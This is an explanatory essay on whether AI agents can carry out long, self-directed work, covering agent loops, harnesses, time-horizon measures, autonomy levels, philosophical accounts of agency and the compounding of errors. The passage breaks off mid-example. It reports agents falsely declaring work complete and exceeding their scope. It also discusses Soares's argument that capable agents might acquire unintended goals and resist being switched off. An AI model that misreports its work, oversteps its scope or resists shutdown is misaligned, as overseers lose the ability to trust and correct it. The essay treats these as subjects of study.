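# Can AI systems carry out long, self-directed work from a goal or a job description?

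## What is being claimed, and how an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, receives the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. The model is nearly always a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a company's payment system. Software developers were early users of agents, for tasks such as fixing a bug, and a single run can now last more than a day. Some people have begun to give agents much looser assignments, like those an employer gives an employee, such as building a product, looking after customers or running a shop.

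Could an agent do such work for weeks or months with nobody directing its steps? That sounds like a single question, but it contains four claims, and each can be true or false separately:

- An agent can finish long-horizon tasks, meaning tasks of many steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- It can direct itself, choosing its own subgoals, priorities and next tasks within an assigned purpose.
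- It can hold a role, a continuing set of duties that comes from a job description, with no fixed list of tasks and no single end point.
- It can do all this without consciousness, that is, without subjective experience.

An AI system can complete tasks without choosing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the company is claiming task completion rather than self-direction. An agent could also choose sensible subgoals and fail at every one. A program that files incoming invoices for a year holds a role in a limited sense, even though no piece of its work lasts more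 than a minute. Whether pursuing a goal requires conscious experience is a separate dispute, mostly among philosophers.

### The loop, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains how Codex, the company's programming agent, works. A harness, the software around the model, supplies tools, memory, instructions, checks and restarts. Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests.

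1. Instruction: the harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the folders that the agent may change, the rules for asking permission, and the user's request.
2. Plan: the model reads the prompt and may draw up a list of steps. Codex includes a tool for recording this list and updating it later.
3. Action: the model produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as "run the tests". The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness carries out the request.
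4. Observation: the harness adds the tool's output, here an error report, to the end of the prompt.
5. Revision: the harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now has the error report in front of it and may ask to open the faulty file, change a line and run the tests again.
6. Stop: the loop ends when the model produces a message for the user in place of another tool request.

That stopping rule includes no check that the work is complete. The agent may end by reporting a real success, asking a question, or reporting a success that never happened. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists declaring the work done too early as a typical failure, along with losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the original goal.

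The loop also creates a memory problem. In Codex, the harness resends the whole history with every call, so the prompt grows at each step. If every step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), call number *n* sends about *nk* tokens, and the run has sent roughly *kn*²/2 in total. At 1,000 tokens a step, the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens after 200 steps, and the run has sent some 20 million. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, but there is still a limit on how much a model can take in at once, called its context window. When the history nears that limit, Codex performs compaction, which replaces the earlier working record with a much shorter version, and then continues.

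### What the harness adds

Compaction loses information, and *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, points out that it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. Its remedy is to keep a complete log of events outside the context window, where the model can look up what the summary left out. If the harness crashes, a new copy can also read the log and resume from the last event.

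Notes are a simpler remedy. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes how a developer at the company used them in a long run. He gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a model of early 2026, an empty project folder and told it to build a design tool. It ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours and produced around 30,000 lines of code. The agent relied on four text files: a specification, a plan with milestones, a set of working instructions, and a running record of status and decisions. After each milestone, it ran tests and fixed any failures before moving on. The developer called the result real and testable, though not ready for production. The specification set the goals, exclusions, technical constraints and conditions for "done", so the agent had little to decide about what was worth building.

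A harness can produce part of that specification itself. Speakers at the AI Engineer Europe 2026 conference described a harness that starts from a request as vague as "build a Slack clone". It first turns the request into a list of features, a progress file and a flag for each feature that records whether it passes its tests. Other harnesses divide the work among subagents. InfoQ (2026) describes a design from Anthropic in which one agent plans, a second produces the work and a third evaluates it, with people calibrating the evaluation at the start.

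Chen and colleagues treat it as an open measurement problem how much of an agent's performance on a long run is due to the model and how much to the harness engineers built around it. They report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish. The relative importance of the two changes with each generation of models. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end work early as it neared its context limit, so they added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not tend to stop early, so the resets were no longer useful.

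### Three lengths that people confuse

"The agent can work for eight hours" may refer to human working time, to running time or to the calendar.

Human working time is how long a skilled person would need for the task. The evaluation organisation METR popularised a measure that uses it, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, says that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, although many readers take it that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they attempt. A task that takes a person eight hours might therefore take an agent an hour or two.

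Running time is how long the loop keeps going, which was 25 hours in the Codex example. A long running time alone proves little, because an agent can spend hours retrying the same broken command.

The calendar length of a role also differs from the time an agent spends running. An agent that looks after a shop for a year might be active for twenty minutes a day, or about 120 hours in total, and a person could do each day's work in a morning. The year is hard because a pricing decision in March affects the cash available in June, and the agent has to keep track of why that decision was made.

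How long a test's tasks take people does not directly show whether a model that completes them could fill a job. METR's note raises the question of whether a model with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, given a manager's usual feedback, or could do that person's whole job alone. The test suite behind the note cannot be used to answer it, because the tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with people, whereas most work lasting months requires collaboration.

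### From a job description to a day's work

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion for completion. A role has neither, as in the one-line job description "run this small shop at a profit."

The shop's profit can be calculated in several ways. It could cover a month or a year, come before or after the owner's own pay, and include or exclude money earned by running down the stock. An agent can choose among these, but the owner may care a good deal about the choice, so a person might have to step in before the work begins.

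The agent then has to work out subgoals, which are to find goods that local customers want, find suppliers, price above cost, limit waste and attract customers. These subgoals conflict. A discount brings in more customers but reduces the margin, and a large stock prevents empty shelves but ties up cash. Self-direction here means choosing among these aims and changing the choice after a bad month. A person would probably still have to sign the lease, open the bank account and set the agent's scope, meaning the actions it may take and the systems and resources it may use.

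The recurring duties are easier. They include counting stock, reordering, paying invoices, answering customers and preparing the tax return. Many of these are verifiable tasks, meaning that a program can check quickly and easily whether they were done correctly. The agent would still need people to unpack boxes and mop the floor.

The agent also faces decisions that nobody listed. A regular customer asks to pay next week. A delivery arrives two crates short with an invoice for the full amount. A stranger writes that the owner promised him half price. A rival opens across the street, and the best response may be to do nothing. Most of these are judgement tasks, meaning that informed people have to assess the quality of the decision, or it shows only months later in the accounts. The agent also has to work out which of these decisions the owner would want a say in.

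Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this last difficulty the activation problem: deciding, without a fresh instruction, whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait or deliberately refrain. He argues that most current agents are reactive because they start only when triggered by a request, a schedule or some other outside event. The distinction between reactive and self-directed agents is less sharp than this suggests, because a harness can start an agent every morning and tell it to look for anything that needs attention, leaving the model to judge what does. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how good that judgement is.

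### How much of the work stays with a person

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they leave to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea remote operation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are based on the user's role. The last column below applies these levels to the shop.

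| Level | The user's part | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help | The owner asks which goods sell slowly, then sets the prices |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent handles orders while the owner negotiates with suppliers |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent plans the season and asks what sort of shop the owner wants |
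| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | The agent runs the shop and asks before any large payment |
| 5. Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent runs the shop |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level as a design decision, separate from its ability. A very capable agent has a low level if its developers make it ask before every action, while even a crude agent can have a high level if it performs calculations unattended in the background. So a company that runs an agent at level 4 has shown that it is willing to give it that much autonomy, but not yet that the agent does the work well. To measure ability, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester first lets the agent work alone. If it misses the required success rate, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds.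 The least help the agent needs to succeed determines its level.

The scale fits a task better than a role. Its worked example is a single request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. An agent could reach level 5 on every such request and still depend on a person to come up with the next one.

### The case that agents still need constant direction

Many informed people think the shop example gives current systems far too much credit. In their view, agents work only under steady human direction, and it is easy to miss where that direction comes from in the long runs. People choose the problem, write the specification, decide what counts as finished and repair the result. The 25-hour Codex run fits this description well.

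The tasks that agents can complete reliably are also much shorter in real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own research to find that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively. Both companies build the models, so one would expect them to have the most skilled users.

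OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because assignments that look complete contain mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances their research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The models' judgement looks weaker still, since METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

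This is a serious case, but "constant" overstates it. TechRadar also gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished research assignments without a person correcting them, clarifying something or making a decision after the start. For assignments that would take a human two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For those of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are compatible with Naam's, since success can fall below 80% early and then decline slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that completes a third of half-day assignments unaided does not need directing at every step, though an employer would be unlikely to keep a person who failed as often. The sceptics' case is much stronger against the claims that agents can direct themselves and hold a role, because OpenAI's researchers chose the assignments.

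Timed tests and company records provide evidence mainly about whether agents can finish long tasks. Simulated businesses and case reports provide evidence about whether they can direct themselves and hold a role. The claim about consciousness depends on philosophical argument. Surveys report what people have experienced or expect, which is weaker evidence on any of the four claims.

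## Does pursuing a goal require consciousness?

Many people doubt that anything without subjective experience, such as the feeling of worry about next month's rent, could really pursue a goal. In their view, an agent that seems to run a shop is only going through the motions, because nothing matters to it. The argument against them has three steps:

1. Pursuing a goal consists in representing an end, choosing means to it, tracking progress and correcting course.
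2. Each of these is a functional capacity. To have it is to have inputs, internal states and outputs that affect one another in the right way.
3. Nobody has shown that any of the four requires experience.

There is no known reason to think that pursuing a goal requires consciousness. This doesn't prove that consciousness is unnecessary, since someone may yet find a reason. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung defines agency without mentioning experience, which makes the two separate as concepts. But he leaves open whether the laws of nature permit a being that has every kind of agency and experiences nothing.

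Most of the dispute is about whether the list of four capacities is complete. Someone who thinks that pursuing a goal also requires caring about it will reject the argument.

### What the four capacities involve

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) gives the best-known account of what it takes to have a goal. It describes predicting a system's behaviour by assuming the system is rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expecting it to act on them. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett argues that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

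Dung adopts a minimum condition for having a goal, which is that the system must aim for some state in many different situations and maintain it when something disturbs it. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because supposing that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict what it does. A chess program and a bacterium that moves away from a harmful chemical both qualify. Dung adds that these patterns exist in the behaviour itself, whether or not anyone interprets them.

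Choosing how to achieve a goal takes more than having a function. A heart can pump well or badly, but nobody thinks it is an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for the difference in how a system learns. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, in which behaviour counts as action when an internal state that tracks some feature of the surroundings causes it, and came to do so through learning. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets is acting in this sense, but a thermostat isn't, because it has learned nothing.

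Butlin considers Dretske's theory too broad because AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also satisfies it. AlexNet labelled a picture, received the correct label, and adjusted itself to make that label more likely. Its answer didn't affect which picture came next, so it had no need to learn means to an end. DQN, by contrast, learned to play Atari games, where each move affected what appeared on the screen next. Its only feedback was the change in score after each move. To play well, it had to learn moves that earned no points immediately but made later points possible.

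It did so by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without specifying the correct action. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it shifts that estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action available there, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that picking up a key earns no points but opens a room with treasure worth 10, that *γ* is 0.9, and that every estimate starts at zero. The first time the system takes the treasure, the error is 10, and its estimate for that action rises. Once the estimate has reached 10, picking up the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system comes to prefer the key to a move that earns a single point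 straight away. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he considers it enough, together with Dretske's conditions, for minimal agency. The formula has no term for experience.

DQN stores the value of actions, so if the treasure became worthless, it would keep collecting keys until new experience corrected its estimates. Dung calls this habitual control. Goal-directed control is more demanding, because the system must represent outcomes and their values separately from actions and use both to decide what to do. Psychologists test animals for it by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing. An animal that promptly presses less was pressing to get the food.

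*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), also by Butlin, argues that AI systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of any agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to model the outcomes of its own possible actions.

Language models are hard to classify under Butlin's distinction. They first learn to predict the next word of a text, which is more like AlexNet's training than DQN's. Later training on tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program with tools, would bring them closer to meeting his condition, because their early actions affect what they read next.

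Tracking progress and correcting course are the easiest capacities to build. Ferreira recounts how the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, showed that a machine can measure how far its current state is from a target and act to reduce the difference. Such feedback does not determine which of several targets to pursue, or for how long.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) deals with that problem in people. Bratman describes plans as commitments that are partial and stable. A shopkeeper decides in January to sell garden furniture in spring and leaves the choice of supplier until later. She does not reopen the decision every morning, and it rules out other uses of the same floor space. Without such commitments, people would spend their limited time and attention repeatedly reconsidering their decisions. Computer scientists borrowed the idea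 for software that keeps separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. The plan file in the 25-hour Codex run served a similar purpose by keeping the milestones fixed while the agent worked out the details. Such commitments require a way to store a decision and a rule for when to reopen it, neither of which obviously requires conscious experience.

Companies are the most familiar example of something that holds a role without feeling anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent if it has states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A firm might maintain a city's buses for thirty years while its entire staff changes, and few people believe that the firm itself has experiences. The holder of a role therefore need not be conscious, but since conscious people make the firm's decisions,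 the example doesn't show that the work could go on with no conscious being involved.

Dung combines several of these accounts. He treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions, so one system can rank higher than another in planning but lower in autonomy. The last column of the table applies his dimensions to the agent in the small shop.

| Dimension | What it takes | The shop agent |
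|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same outcome in varied circumstances | Finds a new supplier when the old one closes |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity, and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge | Needs the harness to start it each morning, but learns what local customers buy |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person's help | Pays invoices but cannot unpack boxes |
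| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | Holds back cash in March for an order in June |
| Intentionality | Acting on reasons that it can examine and accept or reject | Drops a discount after finding a flaw in its own case for it |

If any part of pursuing a goal requires consciousness, it is probably intentionality, or acting for reasons. Some philosophers hold that a reason belongs to an agent only if the agent can consciously bring it to mind. Dung proposes replacing this requirement with the ability to represent a reason as a reason, reflect on it, and endorse or revise it. He acknowledges that this proposal is controversial. The ability is also hard to test for in a language model, because the model can write a fluent account of its reasons whether or not those reasons drove its choice.

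### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. In principle, this could be tested by experiment. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices.

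Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

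and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that is after cheese therefore goes right. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1 and lets the mouse find out through repeated trials. The two chances swap, and the mouse should start going left. Putting the cheese back and making the floor so slippery that *p* = 0.25 has the same effect. If the mouse changes its choice each time, it is choosing because of what its choices bring about.

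Further interventions show what the mouse is pursuing. The experimenter can make the chance of getting cheese the same in either square, then vary the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it was interested in its position only as a way to get cheese. Its interest in the cheese can't be explained this way, because the model includes nothing that the cheese leads to.

The experimenter never needs to know what the mouse feels. When Kenton and colleagues say the mouse must be "aware" of each change, they mean that its behaviour must have had a chance to adjust.

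Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count, because its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy stops adapting when training ends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

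It is less clear whether a language-model agent passes the test. Its model also stops learning after training, but it reads new information in its prompt. If the owner tells the shop agent that discounts no longer attract customers and it stops planning them, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without retraining. The running loop, with its tools and record of events, might therefore pass the test even if the model alone would fail.

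The test has weaknesses as a general definition. Its result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal. The test also treats a person and a robot with exactly the same aim as one agent, so it would have trouble separating a shop owner from a perfectly loyal assistant. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that whether the test finds an agent depends on whether the modeller draws the rules governing each variable as separate variables, even when the situation is essentially the same. It adds that the test is theoretical and that people can't apply it in practice.

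A more basic limitation than these problems with the details is that Kenton and colleagues define agency without mentioning experience, and a definition cannot show that experience is unnecessary. Their work does show that, without mentioning experience, one can state precisely, and in principle test, the difference between pursuing an outcome and merely causing it.

### Objections to the argument

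John Searle would have accepted that a machine could behave in all these ways and still denied that it had goals. He thought the symbols in a computer, like a sentence on paper, are about something only because people use them that way. In his view, only a being capable of consciousness can have thoughts and goals that are about things regardless of how anyone else interprets them. His famous illustration, from 1980, is a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands no Chinese.

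The story relies on an intuition about a man with a book. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that this intuition holds at the scale of a modern model. They estimate that a trained person working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to do by hand the arithmetic GPT-3 uses to summarise one short essay. This estimate weakens the story as an illustration, but it doesn't answer the objection behind it.

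A better reply is that derived goals can still steer behaviour. A chess program can win even though its aim of checkmate came from its programmers. Dennett argued that human purposes are derived too, since natural selection shaped brains in ways that helped genes survive. Butlin's account suggests that goals can also come from a system's own learning. If a system learned to pick up keys because keys led to treasure, that history sets a standard for whether picking up a key succeeds or fails, without an onlooker having to supply one. Searle may still be right that such a system understands nothing, but an owner who assigns a goal to an agent already knows that the goal is derived, and needs to know whether the agent will act on it.

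Another group of philosophers ties agency to life. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argued in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an agent must maintain itself as an individual, be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. For example, finding sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without it.

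Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to large language models. A model is not the product of its own activity, and what it does has no direct effect on it. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals. They find that it is only partly the source of its interactions, because it does nothing until prompted. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and depends on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. Memory systems, planning methods and tools give a model something like those notes. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose itself.

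This objection is stronger than Searle's because it identifies real differences between a bacterium and a language model, but it does not show that pursuing a goal requires consciousness. A bacterium meets the conditions, and few people think that bacteria are conscious. Barandiaran and Almendros also concede that language models easily count as agents for anyone who defines the mind by how it processes information. Their conditions describe a being that has its own purposes and generates its own norms. Most employers don't ask for that, and a shop owner would not want it in an agent running the shop.

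Their point about where the activity comes from matters more for holding a role. Even when a harness starts the agent every morning, a person has usually decided when and why it should start.

A further objection is that a real agent must be conscious, which may seem to follow if agency is a sign of consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, derives a list of indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories. One of them is agency, which they describe as learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals, especially where the goals compete.

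But an indicator can be present without the thing it indicates. Butlin, Long and colleagues treat agency as one of several indicators that make consciousness in a system more likely. They do not claim that a system must be conscious before it can pursue goals. Their list does raise the possibility that anyone who builds a sufficiently flexible agent also builds a conscious one. It would then be wrong to describe that agent as lacking consciousness, but its builders would not have needed to make it conscious first.

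Whether an AI system is conscious matters for another reason, which is that a system with pleasant or unpleasant experiences might deserve moral consideration. Butlin's talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of what else it would need for its experiences to feel good or bad. Knowing that a system was trained with rewards doesn't answer either question.

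### Unconscious goals in people

Psychologists once seemed to have direct evidence that people pursue goals without awareness. In experiments that John Bargh and colleagues published in 2001, some volunteers solved a word-search puzzle containing words about achievement, such as "win" and "succeed". They did better on later puzzles than volunteers whose word search lacked those words, and were more likely to carry on after the experimenter told them to stop. They did not seem to realise that the words had affected them. In 2009, Ran Hassin and colleagues reported that similar cues helped people in a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. This suggested that unconscious goals could guide flexible behaviour as well as habits.

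The evidence has not held up well. Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of Bargh's experiments in 2013 and found no effect in either. Other famous studies of priming, which means influencing people with cues they don't notice or don't connect with their behaviour, have also failed to replicate. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues still found that priming words had a modest average effect on behaviour. But such averages can be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

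Even if the effect were reliable, Bargh's experiments would not show whether a being with no experience at all could do the task. His volunteers were awake, knew that they were solving puzzles, and were trying to solve them. They were unaware only of what had made them try harder. The experiments therefore bear on whether someone must be conscious of where a motive came from, and the argument from the four capacities is stronger without them.

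### Does skill at long tasks bring goals of its own?

The goals discussed so far were assigned to the agent. A separate question is whether an agent that becomes good at long tasks also acquires goals that nobody gave it.

Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), argues that skill at long tasks and "wanting" are more or less the same thing. He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so in Soares's view a system that reliably completes them must keep returning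 to its target after setbacks.

A little experimental evidence links persistence to performance. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before strong performance on long tasks, and measures them with small artificial tests. In its preliminary results, scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. Better models tend to score higher on most tests, so the correlation may reflect general ability. The paper is also about persistence at the assigned task, which is what a user wants.

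Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or its user asked for. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. An AI system might likewise end up with a tangle of aims that matched its training goal only during training. By then it would be skilled at overcoming obstacles, which would include attempts to switch it off.

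In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by contrast, Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources and time. One service might translate a document, while another designs a part and a third checks the design. Large projects combine these services, and people choose among the plans that planning services propose. No single system needs a lasting goal of its own, even if the services together can do everything that a highly capable agent could.

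In a shop, one service would forecast demand, another would draft the orders, and the owner would approve them. The forecasting service would have no reason to resist if the owner closed the business, because its task ends with the forecast.

The two accounts differ over what a competent system does when its assignment changes. Suppose the owner replaces "make a profit" with "close the shop by Friday". If the agent pursues the closure as persistently as it pursued the profit, its wanting came from the instruction, and a new instruction can redirect it. Soares's definition would still count this as wanting, though of a much less worrying kind. Chess programs show how limited such wanting can be. They plan many moves ahead and get round nearly every defence, but they do nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

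This favours Drexler for tasks with clear boundaries. A role is harder to divide among services, because something has to keep track of its purpose as work passes from one service to the next. If the owner does that, the services are not directing themselves. If a harness does it, by storing the goal and starting whichever service comes next, the combined system may keep returning to its target as Soares describes, even though no single model in it has a lasting goal. Efficiency is another reason to use a harness, because work slows down when a person must approve every step.

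Persistence would not have to make such a system dangerous. A reviewer commenting below Soares's essay points out that an AI system could want to finish a long project but want even more to act with integrity, and so choose integrity when the two conflict. People do this fairly often. The reviewer also notes that developers could keep people involved and avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals alone, although there is commercial pressure to build them.

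Soares is probably right that finishing long tasks in a changing world requires persistence. It doesn't follow that the persistence will extend beyond the assignment, and his evolutionary analogy shows only that it could. Agents have drifted from their goals during long runs and have sometimes exceeded their scope, but neither is clear evidence of a rival goal. Drift may be a failure of persistence, and an agent can exceed its scope because it is pursuing the assigned goal too single-mindedly.

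The argument from the four capacities removes the objection that an AI system would need conscious experience to hold a role, but it provides no evidence that any current system succeeds at one. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but regard it as an open empirical question whether such systems can operate as if they were. Their practical worry is that errors build up when no person is there to catch them. They imagine an agent that bakes a cake with 98% accuracy and leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

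## Why long tasks fail, and how agents are built and trained to finish them

An agent's chance of finishing a task falls as the number of steps grows. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes a ten-step task 82% of the time and a hundred-step task 13% of the time. In general, if each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how earlier steps went, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

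| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Small gains in reliability therefore make much longer tasks possible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, generalise the last column to any success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and solving for *n* gives

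*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

so the length roughly doubles each time the error rate halves. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% gains only half a point on a test of single steps, but the task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow for this reason, even while the length of task that models can finish grows exponentially.

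Real agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and fixes a share *r* of its errors, a step stays wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, that is 0.001, so an agent with 99% accuracy performs like one with 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Coding agents benefit greatly because a failed test can reveal a mistake before they build on it. Errors are harder to catch in customer service, where an agent may never learn that a tactless reply drove a customer away.

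Checking can also introduce errors. If the check makes a share *f* of the already correct steps wrong, a step ends up right with probability *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *f* = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, that probability is 0.989, slightly worse than with no check. Some mistakes, such as a payment to a fraudster, are also hard to undo even if the agent notices them quickly.

### A constant risk of failure

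The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), with time in place of steps. In his version, an agent runs the same small risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in skilled-human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The chance of success then halves at regular intervals. If *h* is the half-life, an agent finishes a task of length *t* with probability

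*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

METR's 50% time horizon is the length at which *S* = 0.5, which is *h* itself. The 80% time horizon is the length at which *S* = 0.8, so

*t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent, however capable. The 99% horizon should be only about 1/69 of it, so an agent with a half-life of four hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about three and a half minutes.

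Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, doesn't fit this prediction. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. With a constant risk of failure, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

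So on short tasks the AI's success rate fell faster than the half-life model predicts, and on long tasks it fell more slowly. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent lacked the skill for 16% of tasks of every length and had a half-life of 6 hours 24 minutes on the rest, its success rate would be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR measured. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, but any of them would mean that a good part of the failures came from gaps in skill and not from slips that piled up over time.

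However, The Decoder notes that the measurement rests on a small sample, and METR itself thought the upper end of its estimate for the 50% horizon, more than 20 hours, was probably noise. But OpenAI's figures for its own research assignments show a similar pattern. If the risk of failure were constant over time, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments, so we would expect them to succeed on about 21% of those lasting four to eight hours, but they succeeded on 35%. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because OpenAI's staff may have picked long assignments that suited the agents.

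An employer usually needs an agent to succeed much more than half the time. If the half-life model is too simple in this way, a long 50% horizon is an even worse guide to what an agent can do reliably than Ord's formula suggests.

### Carrying out a finished plan

In both formulas, an agent's reliability stays constant throughout a task. To test that assumption, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

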